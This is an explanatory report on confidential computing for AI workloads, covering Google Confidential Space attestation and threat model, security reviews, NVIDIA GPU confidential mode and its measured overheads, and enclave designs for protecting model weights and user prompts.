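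In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, a review Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) found no existing control that would mitigate the same mistake when the protected data is on Amazon's cloud, AWS. They also doubted that every reader of Google's documentation would understand how much depends on the STABLE check.

The mistake is easy to make because the parties normally test the workload on mock data first. They use a debug image for this, so the policy has to allow debug images. They then have to tighten the policy before the real records arrive.

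A policy can also identify the container by its location, such as a repository and the tag `latest`, which appears in the `image_reference` claim. The developer can upload new code to that location at any time, and a policy that checks only the location will accept it. The `image_digest` claim changes whenever the image does, so a policy that checks it will reject each new release until the hospital updates the policy. The hospital can instead accept any image signed with an agreed key, but then whoever holds the key decides which code is approved.

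In Google's tutorial, the operator tries to run a different container from its own repository, and the identity pool rejects the credential. This shows that the mechanism works, but not which condition caused the rejection, because the policy requires a match on both the name and the digest, and the substitute fails both.

An operator who can change a container's settings can misuse it even if its digest is correct. For example, if the training program reads an environment variable to decide where to send its logs, and the image allows the operator to override that variable, the developer could redirect logs that contain patient details to its own server without changing the container. The two override lines prevent this. If the program needs a setting at launch, the policy can require one specific value.

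The service account line limits who can run the approved code. Without it, a stranger could start the same container in their own project and satisfy every other line. This may be harmless if the program writes its results only to the hospital's storage, but it would let anyone feed the program odd inputs while it holds real records.

### Google's threat model

Google Cloud describes three attackers whom Confidential Space is meant to resist.

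A malicious workload operator controls the VM's disks, network and metadata. The operator can change the disk while the machine is running, intercept connections, attach a serial console, or shrink the VM's memory until the program fails in some untested way. The boot components protect against disk changes by reading each piece of code once, measuring it, and running the copy in memory. The launcher uses TLS to protect against interception. The operator can still point the launcher to a different container, but the token will then contain that container's digest. Google acknowledges that the disk encryption does not stop an operator from restoring an older copy of the encrypted data, but considers such an attack highly complex in this setting.

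A malicious attestation client can send Google Cloud Attestation a log with a valid signature but misleading contents, which the verifier might interpret differently from the machine that wrote it. In Google's example, the kernel's start-up options include the text `c='3,d=e'`. A verifier that split the text at commas would treat `d=e` as a separate option, while the kernel would treat it as part of the value of `c`. Google's verifier avoids this ambiguity by treating the whole line as a single string.

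**A malicious resource owner** supplies data designed to attack the program or expose somebody else's secrets. For example, the hospital could upload malformed records to crash the training program, or skewed ones to learn about the developer's weights. Google recommends careful input handling and differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that a result reveals little about any single record. The workload author has to build both into the program, because Confidential Space does not add them.

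Google leaves two kinds of attack out of scope. The first is an attack on the software supply chain, such as the firmware, the kernel, the container runtime, or a third-party library in the workload. If someone slips malicious code into a library that the training program uses, the approved digest covers that code too, and the hospital releases its records to it. Google expects data owners to have audited the container first. The second is an attack on Google Cloud itself, such as a program that breaks out of its VM into the host. Google counts the hypervisor, the vTPM, the VM's firmware and its own attestation service as parts of Google Cloud, so attacks on them are also out of scope.

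### What NCC Group found

Google had NCC Group review Confidential Space before its launch, and the firm reported finding no vulnerabilities in the components it examined (Gazdag, 2022, *Public Report*). The 2025 assessment covered a later version that adds Intel TDX, Intel's verification service, and data on AWS.

Three consultants spent 34 person-days on the assessment between May 5 and June 2, 2025. They reviewed the launcher's source code, inspected the VM's configuration, tested its exchanges with both attestation services, and wrote a threat model. Intel TDX was out of scope, so they did not assess whether the hardware's isolation holds.

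Pey and colleagues confirmed 12 issues, seven of low severity and five informational. They found no major vulnerability in the design or implementation. Most of the low-severity issues would help an attacker who already runs code inside the VM:

- Google had switched on AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, but the image contained no rules for it to apply.
- Most processes ran as root, the all-powerful user, without a sandbox.
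- The container did not have its own set of user accounts, so a root program that escaped from it would be root on the VM.
- The kernel lacked many recommended defences. For example, it did not insist on a valid signature before loading a kernel module.
- A program in the production image that receives configuration data over HTTP lacked common protections against memory-corruption attacks.

The consultants gave container escape a low rating because each VM runs only one container, which can already read the confidential data. This reasoning is sound for the data, but one of their tests suggests a further risk to the token.

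The consultants wrote containers that sent their attestation tokens out of the VM, then submitted one of those tokens to Google's credential service from their own computer. The service accepted it and returned an access token, which they used to get another for a service account that could decrypt data. They recommended that Google accept a token only from the IP address of the VM that received it. They rated the issue as informational because an attacker must first get the token out of a production VM, and a container that works as intended will not release it.

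However, the test makes an attestation token work like a temporary password. Google's published sample token is valid for one hour. An attacker who exploits a bug in the approved training program for a few seconds could copy the token and use it to download the records from their own machine until it expires. The hospital therefore has reason to block the program's outgoing connections wherever it can and to check the code for anything that logs the token.

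### What a customer who distrusts Google gains

The controls described so far protect the hospital from the developer. How well Confidential Space protects either of them from Google depends on the hardware, the verifier and where the key is stored.

| Set-up | Who signs the evidence | Who verifies it | Who supplies the expected values for firmware and operating system | Who holds the master key |
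|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Google's vTPM | Google | Google | Google |
| Intel TDX, Google as verifier | Intel's hardware | Google | Google | Google |
| Intel TDX, Intel as verifier | Intel's hardware | Intel | Google | Google |
| Intel TDX, Intel as verifier, outside key | Intel's hardware | Intel | Google | AWS or the hospital |

On AMD machines, the hospital gains fairly little against a hostile Google. Memory encryption still hides the records from anyone who inspects the server's memory and keeps them out of crash logs. But Confidential Space uses the original SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a hypervisor that tampers with memory. The attestation evidence comes from the vTPM, which Google runs. According to Google's threat model, an attacker who ran modified firmware after a reboot could replay any measurements they chose, and the hypervisor prevents this by loading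 a clean copy of the firmware each time. That defence works against the developer but would not stop Google, which controls the hypervisor.

Intel TDX moves the root of trust for the evidence to Intel, which the token records in its `attester_tcb` claim. The hypervisor can no longer forge the measurements. But if Google Cloud Attestation checks the quote, the hospital receives only Google's token and cannot see Intel's signature, so Google could issue a false token without touching the enclave. According to Google Cloud, the token's information about security updates shows that the TDX version was current when Google began rolling out the firmware, but does not guarantee that Google's machines meet Intel's latest requirements.

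Since May 2026, customers have been able to choose Intel Trust Authority as the verifier, but only for TDX machines. Google remains in the trust boundary, contrary to Intel's (2025) claim, because Intel checks the VM's firmware and operating system against known-good measurements that Google supplies. Google had also not published the firmware's source code when CENSUS ran its tests.

The NCC Group consultants' summary is also generous in saying that Intel's verification and storage on AWS eliminate the need for implicit trust in Google. In their own threat model, an insider or a state that got into the store of reference values could make Intel's service accept altered firmware, which could expose the records. They judged that breaking into Intel's attestation service would not be enough on its own, because the attacker would also need an accomplice inside Google. Google could therefore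 still expose the hospital's records, but it would have to sign a false reference value for Intel's service to download. That is much riskier for Google than quietly copying a VM's memory, because an audit trail may reveal the false value.

The choice of verifier also matters less if Google holds the key. If the master key is in Cloud KMS and Google runs the identity pool, Google controls the decision to decrypt, no matter who checked the quote. To benefit fully from Intel's verification, the hospital has to keep the master key with AWS or on its own server.

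If the hospital uses its own server, that server becomes the relying party and must validate the token itself by checking its signature, expiry time, and audience (the token's intended recipient). Google Cloud also recommends attesting after the TLS handshake and using a value derived from the session's shared secret as the token's nonce. This prevents relay attacks and would also defeat the trick that the NCC Group consultants used, because a stolen token would not match the thief's own connection.

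### Main releases

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* give these dates:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2022 | Preview |
| March 28, 2023 | General availability |
| November 3, 2023 | Support for signed container images |
| December 5, 2023 | Custom tokens for relying parties outside Google Cloud |
| March 28, 2025 | General availability of tokens for AWS |
| March 31, 2025 | General availability on Intel TDX |
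| April 29, 2026 | General availability with NVIDIA's H100 GPU |
| May 20, 2026 | Intel Trust Authority as an independent verifier |
| August 10, 2026 | Image 260701, with no new features announced |

Until April 2026, Confidential Space was generally available only for CPU workloads, which ruled out training a large model. It still supports only one GPU per VM. Five days after the H100 release, Google reported that the GPU's driver sometimes failed to install and told customers to restart the VM.

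### How other systems release keys

Other systems use the same basic sequence of measuring code, verifying the result and releasing a key. They divide the work differently.

| System | Who verifies the enclave | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Google Confidential Space | Google or Intel | Google, AWS or the customer |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | AWS |
| Azure secure key release | Microsoft | Microsoft |
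| Confidential Containers | The customer, or a service it chooses | The customer, or a service it chooses |

The table shows the usual arrangement for each system. Customers can often substitute their own verifier or key server with some extra work.

AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated VMs that a customer splits off from one of its ordinary AWS machines. Amazon's hypervisor signs a document containing the enclave's measurements, and Amazon's key service checks them against the conditions in the key's policy. The key service encrypts its reply to a public key in the same document, so the customer's own administrators on the parent machine cannot read it. This protects well against insiders at the customer. But Amazon's hypervisor and hardware provide both the isolation and the signature, and no outside chipmaker vouches for them, so a customer who distrusts Amazon gains little.

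**Azure's secure key release** works more like Confidential Space. Microsoft Azure Attestation checks the evidence from a confidential VM and issues a token. The key vault checks the token against a release policy that the owner attached to the key. If the token passes, the vault exports the key to the enclave in encrypted form, whereas Google's Cloud KMS keeps the master key and only decrypts with it.

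**Confidential Containers** is an open-source project that runs containers inside confidential VMs under Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. Its verifier and key server, together called Trustee, can run wherever the customer chooses. The hospital could run them in its own building, so that no cloud company would decide who gets its keys. It would then have to keep the key server secure and available, and collect reference values for every version of the firmware and operating system it accepts.

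## How is the protection extended to GPUs, and what does it cost?

When the hospital's training job passes attestation, its program decrypts the patient records and the developer's weights in the confidential VM's memory, then copies them to a GPU for training. The processor's memory encryption does not cover the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes from each record) for as long as the job runs. On an ordinary GPU, the host's administrators can read and change that memory through address windows that the GPU opens to the rest of the machine.

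A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so the enclave has to include the GPU. Disks and network cards can stay outside it because they only store or carry data, which the customer can encrypt first. NVIDIA first offered this protection on the H100, a GPU from its Hopper generation. It made the feature generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software for running programs on GPUs, at first for VMs with a single GPU.

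### How the H100 joins the enclave

NVIDIA has published overviews of the design, but much of the firmware and software is closed-source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the design works. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, observed the closed parts through modified libraries, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They assumed an attacker who controls the host and can read and alter traffic on PCIe (the link between processor and GPU), install other firmware on the GPU, move the GPU to another VM, or remove it from the machine.

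The GPU starts up in this order:

1. **Secure boot.** A small security processor on the GPU starts first, from code fixed in the chip. The NVIDIA driver in the confidential VM then supplies firmware for the GPU's control processor, and the GPU runs it only if NVIDIA has signed it. The signature matters because the files pass through memory that the host can alter.
2. **Key exchange.** The driver and the control processor agree on a shared secret through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard handshake for hardware devices. They derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move bulk data, with separate keys for each direction.
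3. **Firewall.** The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a "compute protected region" and closes the windows through which the host could reach it. It also hides nearly all its control registers.

The GPU cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, and the VM cannot write directly into the GPU's protected memory. They exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all reach. The VM's driver encrypts a batch of records in private memory and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way under a different key. Each channel also counts its messages, so the GPU rejects any old ciphertext the host tries to replay.

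Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every register address that the host can see, about 4.2 million of them, with the protection off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 addresses still returned other values. NVIDIA does not document what those registers do, and the researchers ask the company to explain why the registers have to stay visible.

The H100 leaves data in the protected region unencrypted and relies on access control, whereas the processor encrypts what a confidential VM writes to main memory. This is because main memory is on separate modules, connected by wires that someone could tap. The H100's memory is in the same sealed package as the GPU chip, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, and Gu and colleagues describe them as difficult and likely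 to damage the chip permanently. The sealed package doesn't protect against software attacks, so a flaw that let someone past the firewall would give them readable weights and records.

When the hospital's job ends, another customer may get the same GPU, so the GPU has to erase the job's leftover data. The driver signs each erase command, and the GPU's security processor checks the signature before overwriting the memory. The security processor can also reset the GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before anything outside can access it again.

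### Attesting the GPU

The hospital needs evidence that its records will go to a genuine H100. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for that key. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. It then uses the identity key to certify the attestation key.

The check runs inside the confidential VM:

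1. The verifier collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
2. It asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It gets a report from the GPU, signed with the attestation key. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board.
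4. It downloads the reference integrity manifests for those versions, which are signed files listing the measurements that NVIDIA expects. It checks the signatures and compares the values.

If everything matches, the VM's user can set the GPU to accept work. As with the VM's own measurements, a match identifies the firmware but does not establish its quality, and the firmware is closed-source.

The GPU's report gives the driver's version but does not measure the copy of the driver running in the VM. That copy negotiates the secret from which all 44 keys are derived. An altered driver could pass the hospital's records to the host unencrypted, and the GPU's report would still pass verification. The hospital therefore needs composite attestation, which combines a quote for the VM with a report for the GPU. Its reference values for the VM have to cover both the driver and the program that checks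 the GPU, so that the hospital can use the quote to confirm that neither has been altered before it relies on the GPU check. An attacker who can forge the VM's quote, as attackers with physical access have done, can hide changes to either one.

In Confidential Space, the attestation token has a claim called `cc_mode`, which records whether the GPU is running in confidential mode. The hospital's access policy in the previous section does not check the GPU, so for a GPU job the hospital would have to add a line requiring the mode to be on. The claim gives much less detail than the measurements in the GPU's own report. Because a Confidential Space VM can have only one GPU, the claim does not need to cover multiple GPUs or the links between them.

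### What Gu and colleagues found exposed

Gu and colleagues then looked at what the host can learn or change while a job runs. They attached an H100 to a VM protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and traced six routes data takes between the two.

| Route | What they found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the control processor | The contents are encrypted, but details of the queue are readable. The host can follow the activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
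| Memory transfers through the control processor | The time a transfer takes reveals something about its size |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when a new fault arrives, which is a low risk |
| Unified memory, which gives processor and GPU a shared address space | Some queue pointers and completion signals are unprotected on the channel that sets up the others |
| Erase commands | They are signed but readable, and the signals that report completion are unprotected |
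| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first and most serious finding is that an attacker on the host can locate the queue of commands shared by the driver and the control processor. The queue is in shared memory, with a table listing the address of each entry. Because the table's first entry is its own address, the attacker can search the machine's memory for a page whose first value equals that page's address, then use the table to find every entry in the queue. The attacker cannot read the encrypted commands, but can see when they arrive and sometimes infer their type from their length.

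The timing leak is smaller. The researchers logged 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took roughly the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that timed them could tell large transfers from small ones.

The completion signals are unprotected because the GPU's security processor can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. Gu and colleagues also found no keys for messages from the processor to the driver. A forged signal might cause the driver to treat an unfinished erase as complete.

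The researchers did not obtain any patient records or model weights through these findings. But the last row of the table matters most to the hospital and the developer, because CUDA moves the datasets, weights and GPU programs. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch encryption keys for the copy engines and the security processor, which fits the design NVIDIA describes. They call their account of the rest reasoned speculation.

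The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper records no reply. It notes that newer drivers have separate keys for erase commands, where older ones reused another key, but does not connect this change to their report. They recommend encrypting the queue details as well, and making the timing of transfers constant or adding noise to it.

### Several GPUs, and the Blackwell generation

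The H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per weight, that holds at most 40 billion weights, and training also needs memory for activations and for the corrections to each weight. Developers therefore split large models across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results many times in each training step. GPUs in the same server exchange these results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and the switches that link those connections.

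On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe that gives all eight GPUs of a server to one confidential VM. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, according to Gu and colleagues, leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap the links or switches between the GPUs could then read activations computed from the hospital's records.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic. NVIDIA also designed it to eliminate the staging buffer, using a set of standards called trusted I/O. A trusted component on the processor side authenticates the GPU and checks its measurements, then passes the evidence to the confidential VM, which decides whether to admit the GPU. Once admitted, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly, and the hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, because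 an admitted GPU with faulty firmware has direct access to the VM's memory.

Trusted I/O needs support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system, which has been slow to arrive. Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with NVIDIA driver version 590. The Linux kernel gained initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the staging buffers were still in place in June with a later driver.

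### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they describe their setup in detail. They used one server with Intel Xeon processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload on the same disks and GPUs, once with Intel TDX and the GPU protection on and once with both off. The serving tests in this table used SGLang, a program for serving language models.

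| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Serving Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion weights, SGLang as shipped | 1 | 2 to 3% less throughput |
| Serving Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights, SGLang as shipped | 1 | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion weights, patched SGLang | 1 | Typically about 1% less throughput, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, patched SGLang | 4 | 1.5% less throughput |
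| The same model | 8 | About 3% less throughput |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% more time |

The 39% comes mostly from the software. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU is already working on the next one. With protection on, the copy goes through the staging buffer and SGLang has to wait for it, so the GPU sits idle between steps. With Qwen3-8B serving 64 requests at a time, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the interval between later tokens rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Nemotron's design rules out this overlap even without protection, so its interval rose only from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

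Asad and Grunseid's patch moves the copying to a separate thread. The table compares an unpatched small model with a patched large one, so it does not isolate the patch's effect. But they report that on a single GPU the patch cut the interval between tokens from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

### Why the overhead falls as the model grows

With protection enabled, the CPU sends an encrypted command each time it launches work on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without protection and 15.7 with it. Protection adds about 12.25 microseconds to each launch, regardless of how much computation the launch contains.

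They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with eight requests at a time and vLLM, another serving program. In each step, the model produces one new token per request, and vLLM makes about 185 launches:

```
185 launches × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds per step
```

Without protection a step took 4.51 milliseconds, and with it 6.79, a difference of 2.28. Suppose the same 185 launches each contained more work. The added time would stay the same while its share shrank:

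| Time per step without protection | Added by protection | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 4.51 ms (as tested) | 2.27 ms | 33% |
| 20 ms | 2.27 ms | 10% |
| 100 ms | 2.27 ms | 2% |

Wider layers and handling more requests at once both increase the arithmetic a model does in each launch. Adding layers helps less, because each layer requires its own launches.

The close match between the formula and the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Asad and Grunseid also get the figure of 185 launches by dividing the measured difference by 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, protection added 3.7 milliseconds, well above the formula's 2.2. With eight GPUs in the VM, each launch took about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds per launch as a minimum.

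A program can avoid most of the added time by recording a whole step in advance as a "CUDA graph", which the GPU replays after a single launch. In the synthetic test, this cut it from 3.7 milliseconds to 0.09. Real serving programs do not get the full benefit. vLLM, for example, splits its recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates the words of a text to each other.

Bulk copies are also much slower with protection. In one test, data moved from processor to GPU at 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. In another, the protected rate was about 10 GB per second. At these rates, a 140 GB model would take between 14 and 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The delay matters little if the weights then stay on the GPU, but it adds up if the server keeps moving them in and out.

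### When a model needs several GPUs

Larger models stop reducing the relative overhead once they no longer fit on one GPU, because the GPUs then have to encrypt everything they exchange. This overhead grows with the number of bytes exchanged, so larger launches do not reduce its share of the run time. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the rate of direct transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18%, and that small writes took about four times as long to arrive. In a common operation that adds up results from all the GPUs, the rate fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. Their paper lists this as a 10% loss, but a drop from 185 to 156 is 16%.

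When a server reads a user's prompt, the GPUs exchange a large amount of data at once. When it writes the answer, they exchange much less per token, and memory delays hide most of the slowdown from protection. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs and 1,024-token prompts, protection reduced throughput by 14.4% for 256-token answers and by 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Most of these measurements were single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. The figure of about 3% in the earlier table is more reliable than the 1.1% because it comes from repeated runs at the longer length.

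The performance loss also depends on how the developer splits the model across GPUs. If several GPUs share the work of each attention layer, they must combine their results at every layer, and longer prompts mean more encrypted traffic. In one test of this set-up, the loss rose from 9% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. In another test, each GPU did the attention work for its own requests, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The two tests used different models and different numbers of GPUs, so only the direction of each trend is informative.

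GPUs constantly exchange data during training. The 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds per step with protection and 13.95 without. If the hospital's job were similar and took ten days unprotected, protection would add a little over a day. Asad and Grunseid say protection usually adds 10 to 13% to training time, but that range excludes their run with FP8, a more compact number format, which took 24% longer with protection.

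Other companies report a wide range of figures. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98% of unprotected performance. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) found matrix multiplication on the related B300 GPU almost exactly as fast with protection as without, and traced the loss in serving to the path between the VM and the GPU, as Asad and Grunseid did. Tinfoil (2026) found that protection added about 1% to the interval between tokens with serving software adapted to it, about 30% with unadapted software on a busy GPU, and over 100% with few simultaneous requests. It also found that protection reduced training throughput by 18 to 32%. Phala and Tinfoil have a commercial interest in confidential AI too, which makes Tinfoil's less flattering numbers more credible. Buyers need to know the serving software and its version to interpret any of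 these percentages.

Protection also disables detailed GPU timing and profiling, which could leak information about protected data, so slow jobs are harder to tune. It also blocks the direct route between a network card and the GPU's memory that clusters use to pass data between servers. On current systems, that data has to go through the processors and encrypted staging buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid tested only a single server and did not measure the delay this adds, which would occur at every exchange in a training run spread over many servers.

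## Whom do enclaves protect when a model is trained or served?

When a model runs in an enclave, whose secrets are safe, and from whom, depends on who holds the decryption keys, who checks the quote, and who has read the code. The hospital, the developer and the cloud company can use enclaves in four ways, each of which protects somebody different.

| Use | Protected party | Adversary | Relying party |
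|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the weights | The developer | The operator, which may be the cloud company or a customer that hosts the model itself | The developer's key server |
| Hiding the prompts | The doctors and their patients | The company that provides the service, and the cloud company it rents from | The doctor's device |
| Joint training | Everyone who contributes data or weights | The other contributors and the cloud company | Each contributor's own key server |
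| Proving which model ran | Anyone affected by the output, such as a patient | A provider that swaps the model or edits the output | Whoever checks the proof, perhaps years later |

### Hiding the weights from the operator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for serving a model on machines that the model's owner does not trust. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.

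In this design, the enclave runs a generic loader. Anyone may be able to inspect the enclave's image, so the loader cannot contain the weights, a key, or even the model's architecture (the order and layout of its calculations). It fetches the encrypted model from storage, attests itself to a key server, receives the key and decrypts the model in protected memory. One loader can serve many models, so the parties do not have to review new code each time the developer releases a model.

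The choice that matters most is where the developer keeps the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

| Location of the key | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service, in the developer's account | It often supports enclave attestation already | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account, can get around the policy |
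| The developer's own server | No outsider can edit the policy | The developer must secure the server and its network link, and check quotes correctly |
| A key server inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key server has to keep running |

Suppose an attacker steals the login of the developer's cloud administrator. The attacker can then find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, add their own account to the policy of the master key that protects them, and decrypt the weights without involving the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key server offline until an enclave needs it.

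They call dangers like this one introduced risks, because the people who build the system bring them in through bad design or configuration. Other introduced risks are easy to overlook:

- The developer retires an enclave because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its measurement from the key policy. An attacker then starts the old version, exploits the flaw, and gets the weights.
- The enclave looks up network addresses over an unencrypted channel, which the host can tamper with.
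- The developer encrypts too much data under one key. Every cipher has a safe limit, and weights are large enough to reach it.
- A thief copies the encrypted weights and waits for the key to leak or the cipher to fail.

Systemic risks come with the components that everybody has to buy. They include a flaw in the processor, malicious code planted at a supplier, and a breakthrough in attacking the encryption. The developer can do little about these except follow disclosures and install patches quickly.

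The adversary may also be an administrator with legitimate access to the confidential VM. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the container management system, can open a command line in a container inside a confidential VM, and the VM's quote would still match. Their prototype therefore attests the application as well as the VM and the GPU. A module in the VM's kernel, covered by the boot measurements, hashes the running AI program and signs the result. A key server then releases the key only to that program, and the kernel refuses to dump the program's memory. With a model of 8 billion weights on an NVIDIA H200, the extra layer added no measurable overhead to an ordinary confidential VM. The confidential VM itself was 35 to 63% slower than an unprotected one, in line with other results for small models.

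How much protection weights need depends on who might steal them. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends enclaves at these levels when they are available, and sets three conditions:

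1. The enclave resists physical attack.
2. The key to the weights originates in the enclave and stays there.
3. The enclave runs only code that somebody has specified in advance, audited and signed.

Today's products do not meet the first condition, because the chipmakers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. The second condition rules out keeping the master key in a cloud company's key service, which is the most convenient option and the usual one in Confidential Space. A careful developer using ordinary cloud products can meet only the third.

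RAND's later guidance, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is looser. This page in RAND's guide to AI security lists commercial products and repeats a claim from Vaultody, a digital-asset storage company, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Neither Intel nor AMD makes that claim. A developer who needs SL4 should follow the 2024 conditions.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda for the whole field, mentions an effort led by the Institute for Science and Technology to develop a standard for SL5, the top level. It lists a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as a separate project from confidential computing, which suggests that Gekker and colleagues do not expect ordinary enclaves to do that job.

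AWS, Google and Microsoft already sell the components for hiding model weights, including enclaves with key release. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA published a reference design in March 2026 that keeps weights encrypted until attestation succeeds. It is less clear whether the leading AI companies have full production systems. Gekker and colleagues describe collaborations between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic, as under way. Training a model entirely inside enclaves, so that even its developer never holds a readable copy, remains a proposal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention it as an option for SL4 and SL5 but leave the design to others.

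### Hiding the prompts from the service provider

When a doctor types a patient's symptoms into the deployed system, the developer running the service may be able to read them. Protecting the developer's weights does not protect the patient's privacy.

Who can read the prompt depends on where it is decrypted. If the developer's web server decrypts the prompt before passing it to the enclave, the developer can read it, and the enclave protects it only from the machine that hosts the model. To keep the developer from reading it too, the doctor's device must encrypt the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

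Google Cloud has published example code that does this on Confidential Space:

1. Each enclave generates a pair of keys when it starts. The private key never leaves it.
2. The enclave requests an attestation token that contains the public key, and publishes the token.
3. The doctor's device gets a list of available enclaves and their tokens from a broker, a service that forwards messages. It checks each token's signature, the container's hash, and whether debug mode is off.
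4. The device picks several enclaves at random and encrypts the prompt separately for each. It includes a public key of its own for the reply.
5. The broker passes the prompt to one enclave that is free. The enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer to the device's key.

The random choice makes it harder for the operator to tell whether two prompts came from the same person. The device can also connect through a relay run by another company, which hides its network address from the broker.

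According to Google Cloud, one of the design's aims is to prevent both the operator and Google's staff from accessing user data. But the sample token in its documentation comes from an AMD SEV machine, where Google runs both the virtual security chip that signs the evidence and the service that verifies it. The design can keep out the developer, but users largely have to trust Google's assurance that Google itself can't access their data. Google Cloud also presents the code as an example that lacks features a real service would need, such as access control.

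Apple, Meta and Google run such systems for consumers. All three promise that they cannot read what users send, but outsiders can check some of these promises more thoroughly than others.

| System | In use or announced | Who can check the code, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since October 2024 | Anyone can download the server software and run it in Apple's research environment. Devices talk only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log |
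| Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp | Announced April 2025 | The app compares the server's measurements with a log that an outside company keeps. Trail of Bits has reviewed the system |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Announced November 2025 | NCC Group reviewed the system at Google's request |

Apple offers outsiders the most to examine. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, explains that attestation lets researchers confirm that Apple's servers run the same software they are studying, and that users can check the status of that software by reviewing transparency logs on their own devices. Meta's arrangement is similar in outline, but Sardar and colleagues still counted its connection protocol as vulnerable to relay attacks in September 2026. Google's users depend more on the hired reviewers. NCC Group concluded that Google had strictly limited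 the exposure of user data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it, which is a risk that users might worry about.

### Can the provider really not see the prompts?

Companies often say they "cannot" read prompts processed in an enclave. This is true only if the user's device checks the attestation and someone has examined the code that the attestation identifies.

Any client can request an enclave's quote, but the quote protects users only if the client checks it. If the doctor's app skips the check, or accepts any valid signature without comparing the measurements, it will encrypt prompts even to a program that copies them to disk. The service provider usually writes the app too, as Apple does with the iPhone's software and Meta does with WhatsApp. A user who distrusts the company's servers therefore still has to trust its app, although researchers can examine an app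 that everybody downloads. A hospital could avoid relying on the provider's app by having someone else write the client.

Examining the code is harder. The enclave has to decrypt the prompt to answer it, so every protection after that comes from the software. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* points out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to forget a request. Someone has to read the program to check that it discards the prompt.

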